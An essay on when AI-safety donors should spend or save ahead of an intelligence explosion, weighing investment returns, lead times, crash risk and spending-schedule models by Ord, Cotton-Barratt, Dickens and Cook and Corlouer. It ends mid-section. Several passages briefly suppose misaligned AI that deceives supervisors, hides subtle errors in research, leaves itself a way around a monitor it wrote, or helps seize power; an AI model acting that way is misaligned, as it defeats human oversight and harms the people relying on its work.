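This argument shows that a donor can't gain a larger share of total funding by holding the same assets as everyone else. Waiting could still be right, because the good a donor does may not be proportional to their share. If it were, an extra dollar would do half as much good each time total funding doubled. In the example, total funding grows from $2 billion to $1,010 billion, or about nine doublings, while the donor's money grows tenfold. Waiting does more good if each doubling reduces the value of an extra dollar by less than about 23%.

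The example may also exaggerate how much money is coming. Stein-Perlman's $100 billion for AI safety is a total, not a yearly amount. If donors spent it evenly over ten years, and share prices rose tenfold, yearly funding would grow from $2 billion to $110 billion in the same calculation. Waiting would then be better if each doubling of yearly funding reduced the value of an extra dollar by less than about 33%.

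Stein-Perlman guesses that doubling the rate of spending on today's AI safety charities would roughly halve the value of further grants. This matches Carol N's assumption and makes waiting look bad in both versions of the example. But his guess is about a field that has to hire people. If donors could instead pay for almost any number of AIs that do good research, the value of further grants might fall much more slowly, and MacAskill could be right even though funding grows faster than investments.

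Stein-Perlman recommends spending more now, even though he expects higher returns than most investors do. If investments double every year, about $2 billion today could fund charities at $1 billion a year for eight years. He estimates that about 30 times as much money is available as AI safety organisations can use. A donor who expects the field to have money left over gives up very little by spending some of it today. Stein-Perlman says this advice doesn't depend on his forecast of returns. It does assume that funding will increase, and that the donor will either receive some of the new money or share the goals of those who do.

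Carol N and MacAskill also disagree about how much there is to fund today. MacAskill thinks donors should fund the good opportunities that already exist, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N points to politics, where she expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and probably a lot more in 2028. She considers it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion. Stein-Perlman also thinks American donors can do more good through politics than through charities. A donor who saves until 2030 will miss the next presidential election, which falls within the period that Manifund's figure covers.

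Her other suggestions are less persuasive. She proposes buying Hampshire College and giving $100 million to Manifund's own regranting programme, which lets chosen people make grants with donors' money. She jokes that she has spent a few hundred million dollars in five seconds, but MacAskill's question is how much good the spending would do, not how fast it could happen. Manifund also has an obvious interest in the answer.

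### Whether AI can do the work safely

MacAskill suggests that donors might eventually let "some aligned AI", meaning AI that pursues the goals people intend, run their foundations. Carol N thinks this amounts to letting AI take over. She argues that if donors wait until AI is much better and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, humans have already given up much of their influence. She would rather spend while people still have power and increase the use of AI for good while they can control it.

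Buying research from AI is less drastic than giving it control of a foundation. A donor can pay AI systems to look for flaws in a hospital's software without letting them decide how to spend the next billion. Even so, the research is useful only if people can tell whether it is good. They can test a security patch or check a formal proof, but they can't test a new theory of population ethics in the same way, and if the AI that wrote it has subtly bad values, the errors may be very hard to find. Some of the neglected subjects MacAskill wants AI to work on are therefore among those where it is hardest to trust.

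Alignment research has a similar problem. Donors need it most if AI is untrustworthy, which is also when AI labour is least suitable for doing it. The best hope is that models good enough to help, but too weak to deceive their supervisors, can make the next models safer. The early part of the explosion would then be a valuable time to spend money, but it might be very short. Donors would need to have staff, contracts and ways of checking the work in place before the explosion began.

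### Catastrophe and the value of surviving

Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". In the passage that a reader posted under Carol N's article, he writes that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He accepts some hedging between different futures and doesn't object to people saving for their own use. The reader added that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the episode.

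Some leading experts think the risk is high. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

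A 50% chance of disaster halves the expected value of saved money, but if the money would otherwise grow tenfold, its expected value would still be five times the original amount. The stronger argument for spending now is that the money might make disaster less likely. Christiano wants developers to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. A donor who agrees can fund lobbying or security research now, but not after a disaster.

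Carol N attributes part of the disagreement between MacAskill and Mowshowitz to how much they think futures in which humanity survives differ in value. MacAskill believes some would be enormously better than others, so aiming for the best could be far more valuable than preventing extinction. Let s be the chance that humanity survives, and v the average value of the futures in which it does, as a fraction of the best possible one. If extinction counts as zero, the expected value of the future is s × v. Raising s by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v, and raising v by one percentage point adds 0.01 × s.

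Suppose the chance of survival, s, is 0.5. If v is 0.1 because most surviving futures waste nearly all of their potential, raising v by a percentage point is worth five times as much as raising s by one. If v is 0.9, raising s is worth 1.8 times as much. Someone who holds MacAskill's view can therefore accept Christiano's estimate and still care more about improving the futures in which people survive. The calculation leaves out how much a donor would have to spend to raise either by a percentage point.

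Carol N says that this view makes saving more reasonable, because it may become clearer during the explosion how to influence the long-run future. But some of the work of influencing it has to start early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to stop civilisation from committing too soon to one path, including preventing a dictatorship after AGI, putting off decisions about who governs space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing the intelligence explosion. A donor who waits until the explosion is nearly over can't slow it, and it is much easier to put an expiry date into a treaty before governments sign it. So even a donor who agrees with MacAskill about the value of different futures has reason to spend some money before the explosion.

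Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI may speed it up. This depends on how the donor invests. A donor who buys newly issued shares gives money to the company, which can spend it on computers. Buying existing shares pays the previous owner, and helps the company only by slightly raising the price at which it can sell new ones. An employee who keeps their shares provides no new money. The objection is strongest for donors who fund young AI companies directly, which is also one of the more plausible ways to earn a hundredfold return.

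### Buying distant galaxies

Stein-Perlman takes seriously the possibility that money left after the intelligence explosion might buy a share of the resources beyond Earth. Other galaxies contain vast amounts of matter and energy, and a superintelligent civilisation might eventually reach many of them. An altruist who controlled some of these galaxies could make sure they were used well. This would work only if property rights survived the arrival of superintelligence and wealth could buy control of galaxies.

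Stein-Perlman thinks holding money for the transition looks worse than funding more AI safety work at today's margin, even if the donor's investments grow a hundredfold as a fraction of global wealth. That is much more demanding than an ordinary hundredfold return, because if everyone becomes 100 times richer, the donor's share of the galaxies doesn't change.

A donor with $1 billion owns about 0.0002% of global wealth, which is about $500 trillion. If that fraction grows a hundredfold, it becomes 0.02%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that property rights survive and that galaxies are for sale at prices in line with total wealth. The donor then controls 0.004% of the resources in expectation. If other owners would use their resources for nothing of value, this is worth about as much as a 0.004 percentage point increase in the chance that all of the resources go to good use. On these rough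 numbers, safety work costing $1 billion would do better if it had more than a one-in-25,000 chance of turning a worthless future into a good one. The case for buying galaxies is even weaker if the other owners would use much of their share well.

Stein-Perlman therefore advises against saving for this purpose now. He thinks doing so could become competitive if safety funding grows enough to use up the better opportunities, and that altruists may have nothing else to buy after the explosion.

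He is less sure about buying AI labour for safety research during the explosion. It might absorb almost unlimited sums, but he warns that even if it proves important, donors may not be able to spend more than $10 billion in today's money on it effectively. MacAskill's plan depends on this limit being high. If it is low, the field already has enough savings to buy all the AI labour it can use, and another donor who waits will add little.

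### If AI shares crash

AI investments can fail even if AI succeeds. Manifund gave the Situational Awareness fund as an example of an obvious investment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI soon, founded the fund. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 5, 2026* (2026), the investment firm Citadel had its best month in years after buying the fund's "wreckage" at a discount. In July, shares in semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value.

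Single companies are riskier still. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied around 26,000 American shares since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. The most common result was a complete loss, and 4% of companies produced the market's entire net gain. Anthropic may well belong to the 4%, but many of its employees have most of their wealth in it.

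Some large donors have chosen to hold their money. When Anthropic staff could sell shares in April, buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted because staff preferred to keep theirs. The price then rose a great deal. Others may soon want to sell but be unable to. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), and Stein-Perlman expected that staff, founders and investors would probably have to wait six months after the listing before they could sell freely. That would be around May 2027. If Christiano's one-in-three scenario came true, much of the money for AI safety might become available only when the crucial decisions were already under way.

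A crash would make many donors poorer at once, so charities would lose funding from several supporters together. An extra dollar would do the most good when the fewest people could give it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made this point after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor.

Suppose that all other donors hold AI shares, which are equally likely to rise tenfold or to lose 80% of their value. A dollar given today does 1 unit of good, and an extra dollar does half as much good each time total funding doubles.

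| | Boom | Crash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors' money, compared with today | 10 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Good done by each dollar given then | 0.1 | 5 | 2.55 |
| Good done by a dollar saved in AI shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good done by a dollar saved in cash | 0.1 | 5 | 2.55 |

The AI shares return 5.1 times the original money on average, but saving in them does no more good than giving today. In the boom the donor has ten times as much money, but so does everyone else. Cash earns nothing but does more than twice as much good on average, because it is still there after the crash. It remains the better choice as long as the chance of a crash is above about 18%. If many donors held cash, a crash would leave more money in the field and the advantage of cash would shrink.

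AI safety may be an exception, because AI shares could be worth most when safety work most needs funding. If the shares soar because AI is advancing quickly, there may be a great deal of safety work to do and little time to do it. If they crash because AI has stalled, the danger is less urgent. In the example, AI shares beat cash if a dollar would do more than about 4.4 times as much good in the boom as in the crash, given the same total funding. That is quite possible for a donor who expects an intelligence explosion.

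But AI shares can also crash while AI continues to advance. Competition could wipe out developers' profits, a war could cut off the supply of chips, or a government could take over the leading companies. The danger from AI would be as great as before, but most of the money for reducing it would be gone. Malaria charities would be in a similar position after any crash, because just as many people would still need mosquito nets.

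A donor who follows MacAskill can protect against this by selling some AI shares and keeping several years of planned grants in safer investments. If the boom continues, the donor will have less to spend during the explosion, but on Manifund's view other people will have plenty of money by then.

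## Work that cannot be left until after AI arrives

Money that a donor saves for the transition can only help with problems that are still open by then. The strongest argument for leaving problems until later is that superintelligence would solve them better and faster than people can now. People can ask an aligned superintelligence for vaccines, treaties and economic policies, while a badly misaligned one will take over regardless of how people prepared on other subjects. So alignment seems to be the only problem that people need to work on today.

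MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this argument, but they accept it for many kinds of work, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon search for drugs far faster than chemists can, a manual search today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. Suppose a laboratory finds one promising compound a year, and in four years AI begins to find 100 a year. After ten years, the laboratory's first four years of work will account for 4 of 604 compounds. Those four may not reach patients first, because they could still be in clinical trials when AI finds better ones.

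MacAskill and Moorhouse give exceptions to the argument for waiting: challenges that arrive before superintelligence, opportunities that close early, and work that changes when and how people use AI's advice. The argument fails in these cases because it assumes that superintelligence arrives in a single moment, that nothing decisive happens before then, and that afterwards everyone gets good advice and takes it.

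### Exceptions to leaving problems for later

AI that falls well short of superintelligence could help a politician or the head of an AI company seize complete control of a country. Superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power afterwards, because the people who had seized power would control it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI alone, since AI would find a takeover easier with help from people who already have power. The same AI might help courts and journalists detect a plot, which would spare people some of the defensive work, but the defences have to be in place before such a plot could succeed.

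An opportunity can close long before the problem it concerns becomes urgent. Large-scale asteroid mining may be decades away, but in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. A country with an enormous lead in AI could ignore a treaty, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if a grab for resources clearly broke international law. This is plausible if the lead is small, but doubtful if it is overwhelming. Some other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence.

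People may also fail to use good advice when it becomes available. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their procurement rules, agree confidentiality terms with developers and train staff before the intelligence explosion begins. If AI produces a century of technological progress in ten years, a department that takes six months to approve a system will miss five years' worth of ordinary progress. These reforms cost little and would be useful even if AGI took decades, so they are among the easiest of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations to accept.

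### What to do first about a distant danger

Someone who decides not to wait still has to choose what to work on. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers how the value of work to reduce existential risk depends on when people do it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

Ord compares our view of the future to nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, and then find that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI developers were going to do the same work anyway. The closer a danger is, the more people know about how to reduce it, and the better their tools are. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

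Other work is more valuable early. Changing a field's direction does more good before hundreds of people have trained for the wrong task. A skill learned at the start of a career is useful for longer. Recruitment can compound as recruits bring in others, and Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, which Ord calls serial depth, so hiring more people at the end doesn't help much. But he doubts that this requires starting decades ahead.

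Ord therefore recommended that people spend the following decade mostly on setting direction, building skill and growing the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a danger is real or makes a new field respectable. An early reply to the essay made the second point more strongly, arguing that interesting research is better than talk at attracting people who want to do research rather than discuss it.

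The advice relied on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. To turn one hour into a hundred over 25 years, a movement has to grow by about 20% a year. At that rate, one hour becomes only two and a half in five years. Growth of 20% is realistic, since Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, at 10–25% a year. But someone who expects AGI within five years has much less reason to build a movement than Ord had in 2014. They also have less reason to put off research, because they can now study AI systems that did not exist in 2014.

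AI may also reduce the value of what people gain from early work. A researcher who spends five years learning a skill may find that AI has it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that machine-learning researchers currently influence AI companies by choosing where to work, and expect most of that influence to disappear once AI automates the researchers' jobs. Trust, money and political office should keep their value longer than technical skill.

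Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results.

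### Whether to plan for AI that comes soon

A year after Ord's essay, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to concentrate on early arrival even if it is unlikely. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have joined the field, they will have had less time to work, and nobody will be able to help later. People who work today can therefore make up a large share of everyone who ever works on the early-arrival version of the problem.

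In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) distinguishes between AI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) and "later" (in 20 to 70 years). He assumes that nobody knows even roughly how hard it is to make AI safe, so each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. An extra year of research then matters ten times as much if the field will do 100 years of work in total than if it will do 1,000.

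Multiplying the three ratios in the table gives the value of work aimed at AI arriving soon relative to work aimed at AI arriving later. The estimates come from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon / chance of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon / relevance if it comes later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
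| Total work done in time if AI comes later / total if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so an extra year of work on the "soon" problem is worth about three times as much, even though AI soon is less than a quarter as likely. This figure is very uncertain, as the lowest estimates multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150.

This calculation leaves out how today's work affects the amount of work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which any percentage increase in the work done so far raises all later totals by the same percentage. The "soon" problem then has an advantage only because less work has been done on it so far. By the median estimate, people had done three times as much work on the "later" problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Under this model, work on the "later" problem is worth about one and a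 half times as much as work on the "soon" problem. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded only that the field might be neglecting early scenarios.

His estimates are eleven years old. The chance of AI by 2035 now looks much higher than it did to his colleagues, which strengthens the case for planning for it. But many more people now work on AI safety, which weakens the claim that hardly anyone will have prepared.

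Researchers at Forethought also estimate that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is 30–50% more valuable when AI fully automates AI research by 2035 than when it does so by 2027. The main reason is that a fast, early intelligence explosion makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. This difference would lower the 3.3 in Cotton-Barratt's first model to between 2.2 and 2.5, which wouldn't change the answer by itself.

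Forethought concludes that whether people should focus on scenarios where AI arrives soon or later depends on what they can offer. Researchers and policy experts who can start now should probably focus on early arrival, because talent would then be scarcer than money. Funders may have more effect if AI takes longer, since they need time to find good uses for large sums. People who want to improve the futures in which humanity survives should focus on scenarios where AI is more than ten years away.

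Preparing for early AI doesn't always compete with preparing for late AI. One reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. A method for detecting deception in today's models could be out of date by 2040, but the researchers who developed it would still have learned a great deal. A recruitment programme for schoolchildren does almost nothing for AI safety if AGI arrives next year.

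Cotton-Barratt also doesn't consider work that AI does itself. Suppose people will do 1,000 years of safety research before superintelligence arrives, and AI will do the equivalent of 99,000 more in the last few months. The total is then 100 times larger, so on his assumptions an extra year of human research matters only a hundredth as much. The argument for leaving problems to AI would then apply even to early scenarios, but only for work that AI can finish in those few months.

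### Lead time

A project's lead time is how long it takes to have any effect, however much money it gets. *Broad Timelines* puts the lead time of a book at about five years, including the wait for a publisher and at least another year for readers to act on it. Ord sees a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The reader who favours planning for early AI gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, which would halve the book's value. The book may still be worth writing if its author has nothing else nearly as useful to do. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

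Organisations often take years to build. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. AI governance was an unfamiliar idea when a colleague described it to Ord ten years ago, and now hundreds of people work on it. Money could have paid for more staff in both cases, but people's trust in an organisation also depends on what they have seen it do. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation that would test the character of AI models, such as whether they are honest and refuse the right requests, and hold developers to their own published standards. AI might eventually run all these tests in an afternoon, but governments would still want to know whether the organisation had treated several companies fairly over several years.

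Laws and official decisions follow procedures that take time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. Some delays remain even in an emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. Frightened legislators can move much faster. The United States passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. But a law passed this quickly has to draw on ideas that already exist, and few people have time to read it.

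Trials of resilient food are slow for a different reason, which is that crops take time to grow. Researchers want to know which crops and methods could still feed people if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption blocked sunlight and ruined harvests for years. AI can suggest varieties of potato, but somebody has to plant them and wait. A larger budget pays for more fields in the same season, but it doesn't make the crops grow faster, and the second season's trial may depend on the results of the first.

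A stockpile of masks, medicines or grain is easier to speed up. Suppliers can add shifts or factories until they run out of machines and materials. If L is the time that money can't shorten, W is the remaining time at a normal budget, and m is the number of times larger the actual budget is, the project takes

L + W / m

The table gives illustrative figures in months.

| Project | L | W | Total at normal budget | Total at four times the budget |
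|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask stockpile | 6 | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Law on AI oversight | 30 | 6 | 36 | 31.5 |
| Food trial over three yearly seasons | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A donor with a large reserve and a year's warning could still build the mask stockpile, but no amount of money could finish the food trial in that time. Someone who wants to save most of their money for the transition should pay for the slow parts of a project now and leave the parts that money can speed up until later. For the stockpile, this might mean choosing suppliers, testing designs and keeping a spare production line, while buying only some of the masks. The reserve is less useful if everyone wants masks at once. In early 2020, governments outbid one another for a limited supply, and extra money affected who got masks more than how many were available.

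A long lead time is a reason to start immediately, but it also makes it more likely that AGI will arrive before the work is finished. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a three-year trial that starts now has a 51% chance of finishing first. If it starts a year late, the chance falls to 41%. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in two years shouldn't start the trial unless its results would still be useful afterwards.

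### Testing four projects

A project's lead time determines how early it must start to be ready by a certain date. A project can usually wait until AI arrives if nobody needs it before the transition. If people do need it by then, it can wait only if money or AI can speed it up enough to finish in time and people will trust AI with the work.

| Project | Must it come first? | Can money or AI compress it? | Will people trust AI with it? | When to start |
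|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tool | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if tests catch its mistakes | Usually later |
| Proof in pure mathematics | No | Yes | Yes, if a computer can check it | Later |
| Law on AI oversight | Yes | Drafting, but not much of the rest | For drafts and advice | Now |
| Stockpile | Yes, if it protects against dangers during the transition | Partly | They can inspect the goods themselves | Slow parts now |

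A company that wants better accounting software can generally leave most of the coding to later AI, but a government that wants a secure way to use AI advice during the intelligence explosion needs the software when the explosion begins. AI can write such a tool quickly, but approval and training take longer. Trust is hardest to establish for a program that monitors AI. If a misaligned AI wrote the monitor, it might have left itself a way around it, so people need independent tests before they rely on the monitor.

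In pure mathematics, AI has already made waiting look sensible for people who only want to know whether a statement is true. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

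People could trust the 17-million-line proof without reading it because Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within about a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement. This was possible because people had already built the checkers and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had carefully examined the library's statement of the hypothesis. This earlier work determined how quickly anyone could use what AI produced, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's third exception.

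Checking a proof is much faster than understanding it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann hypothesis proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize for the problem, according to 科学网's Chinese news report *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026).

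Alessandro Maria Masullo had meanwhile written a 900-page draft proof without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge announced his proof, but hadn't finished writing it by then. Mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, they may learn more from it than from Alpöge's proof, because a person wrote it for other people to read. Someone who does mathematics to understand it, or because they enjoy it, has less reason to wait for AI than someone who only needs the answer.

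A law on AI oversight meets none of the conditions for waiting. It has to apply during the transition, and AI can't do much to shorten elections, hearings or negotiations between parties. AI can draft clauses and look for loopholes, but people have good reason not to let it decide how closely they should supervise it. The main argument for delay is Ord's point about short sight, since a law written for today's models may not suit later ones. Legislators can reduce this problem by agreeing on a trigger in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking the start of the intelligence explosion by an event such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. A law could give a regulator stronger powers once that happened, and leave the technical details to be settled then.

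The case for the stockpile depends mainly on what it protects against. MacAskill and Moorhouse list highly destructive technologies among the challenges that may arrive before superintelligence can help, and an engineered pandemic is one example. AI might design a better mask in a day, but existing factories would still have to make it. People can also test a mask without trusting whoever designed it. But supplies expire, so a $100 million stockpile that lasts five years costs about $20 million a year to keep ready. If there is a 1% chance each year that people will need it, the stockpile is worth buying if it would then prevent more than $2 billion of harm.

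## How fast to spend when the arrival date is unknown

A donor who pays for the slow parts of a project now still has to decide how quickly to spend the rest of their money. Unspent money can grow, but AGI may arrive before they have used it.

### Holding a dollar for one more year

Suppose a dollar is useful only before AGI. It earns a return of r a year, and the arrival hazard is h. After a year the dollar has grown to 1 + r, with a 1 − h chance that it is still useful. Waiting a year therefore helps when

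(1 + r) × (1 − h) > 1

This is true whenever h is below r / (1 + r).

| Yearly return | Waiting helps if the hazard is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 7% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates that imply a hazard below 2% a year until 2039, so a donor who agrees with the panel should wait at every rate of return in the table. Lifland and colleagues see a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028. A donor who accepts the 35% estimate should spend now unless they expect their investments to earn more than 54% in total by then. At 65%, they should spend now unless they expect to earn more than 186%.

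Looking only one year ahead can mislead if the hazard is about to fall. Someone who thinks current methods will either reach AGI soon or stall might put the hazard at 10% this year and 2% a year afterwards. If they earn 7% a year, a dollar held for one year has an expected value of 96 cents, but this rises to $1.01 after two years and $1.06 after three, so they should hold the money through the risky year.

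The rule is also all-or-nothing. If the hazard is above the limit, the donor should give everything away today. If it stays below the limit forever, the donor should wait every year for the same reason, and so will never give anything.

### How diminishing returns produce a schedule

Spending everything in one year makes sense only if the last dollar does as much good as the first. Usually it does less, because the best projects get their money first. Let the good done in a year be proportional to that year's spending raised to the power e. If e is 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces 23% more good, so it pays to spread the money over several years. When r and h stay constant, the best plan is to give away the same share of the remaining money at the start of each year:

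share = 1 − [(1 − h) × (1 + r)^e]^(1 / (1 − e))

The table gives this share for e = 0.3.

| Yearly hazard | 7% return | 20% return | 50% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| 5% | 4% | Hold | Hold |
| 10% | 11% | 7% | Hold |
| 20% | 25% | 21% | 13% |
| 35% | 44% | 42% | 36% |

"Hold" means the money grows fast enough to make every delay worthwhile. A 50% return won't last forever, so in practice "hold" means waiting to spend until the return falls or the hazard rises.

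At a high hazard, the return matters much less than it did under the simple rule. At a 35% hazard, raising the return from 7% to 50% cuts the yearly share only from 44% to 36%. The product (1 + r) × (1 − h) now determines whether yearly gifts should grow or shrink. At a 7% return and a 5% hazard, it is slightly above one, and each gift is about 2% larger than the last. At the same return and a 20% hazard, it is 0.86, and each gift is a fifth smaller than the last.

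If returns diminish so that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, the best share of remaining money to give away each year is h, the yearly chance that AGI arrives. A donor who puts that chance at 10% should give away 10% of what they have left each year, whatever their investments earn.

A donor who spends quickly may look foolish if AGI doesn't arrive. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that even if a 1% chance of early AI is the right estimate, people will probably decide afterwards that the chance was close to zero. He thought this discouraged people too much from preparing for early arrival.

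### A model in which money is useful after AGI

Michael Dickens, who put much of his earnings from a technology start-up into a charitable fund, has written two models of how fast to give. One, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor. Once a decade, the donor chooses how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the donor has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donor can spend the remaining money on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest expected value, counting leftover money by its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount of value.

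In the model, if the median date for AGI is 2050, the median from surveys of that time, the donor should spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely. Spending should then rise to about 3% of the money a year in the decades around 2050, and fall again if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, the donor should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is only ten years away, the donor should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards.

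Even 5% is slow for someone with a ten-year median, since about half of the original money will still be unspent after a decade. The main cause seems to be the value the model gives to leftover money. An earlier draft, which counted only the risk of extinction, recommended spending a much larger share each decade and in some cases everything at once. Dickens worried that this made the question trivial, because someone who can buy only one thing will spend a lot on it. But the published version overcorrects by valuing humanity's survival only for what the donor can then buy, which gives no weight to everyone else's lives. A donor willing to give up all their money to prevent extinction should spend faster than the model recommends.

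The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In reply to a reader who thought people were scarcer than money, Dickens tried the same model with labour. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date for AGI was 2050. In the resulting schedule, everyone recruits until 2050, and about 30% of the labour moves to research in each decade after that. If AGI arrived in 2045, nobody would have done any safety research. In the model, the benefit of waiting while the field grows so fast outweighs this risk.

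### A model in which only success counts

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) models a single donor who controls all the money for AI safety. The model counts only the chance that AGI goes well and gives leftover money no value. The donor buys research and influence over what AI developers do, for example through personal contacts or laws. Research loses about 3% of its value a year and influence about 22%, because the people the donor has influenced may no longer be the ones building AGI. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, eventually costing 50 times what it did in 2015.

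Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S0)))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, S0 is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how quickly the chance rises around S0. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparation helps most near S0 and adds little when preparedness is far below or above it. For each possible arrival year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success. It adds up the results, discounted by 2% a year for other disasters, and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

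The table shows the recommended yearly spending for 2022–2030 as a share of the donor's money. The gain is how much the total improves over spending 4% every year. Safety is "easy", "medium" or "hard" if the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4%, respectively, had AGI arrived in 2022.

| Median date of AGI | Easy: spend | Easy: gain | Medium: spend | Medium: gain | Hard: spend | Hard: gain |
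|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 38% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 12% |
| 2040 | 18% | 18% | 12% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| 2050 | 15% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 5–6.5% | 2% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 39% would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year and concluded that it should spend at least 5%. The recommended schedules were generally 5–15% better than spending only each year's investment returns.

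If safety is hard, the donor should spend fastest when AGI is near and slowest when it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A donor who starts at the flat bottom of the curve gains little from moderate spending. They can save until they can afford to reach the steep part if AGI is decades away, but they have to try at once if it is eight years away. The donor's wealth matters for the same reason. In the model, a donor with ten times as much money spends much faster, and one with a tenth as much saves.

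In the model, saving for late arrival is rarely the best choice for someone who expects AGI soon. Cook and Corlouer found a case with a median arrival date of 2030 in which it was, but only when the chance of success was almost zero at first, the discount rate was low, and research was a good substitute for influence.

### How much to trust the 5–35%

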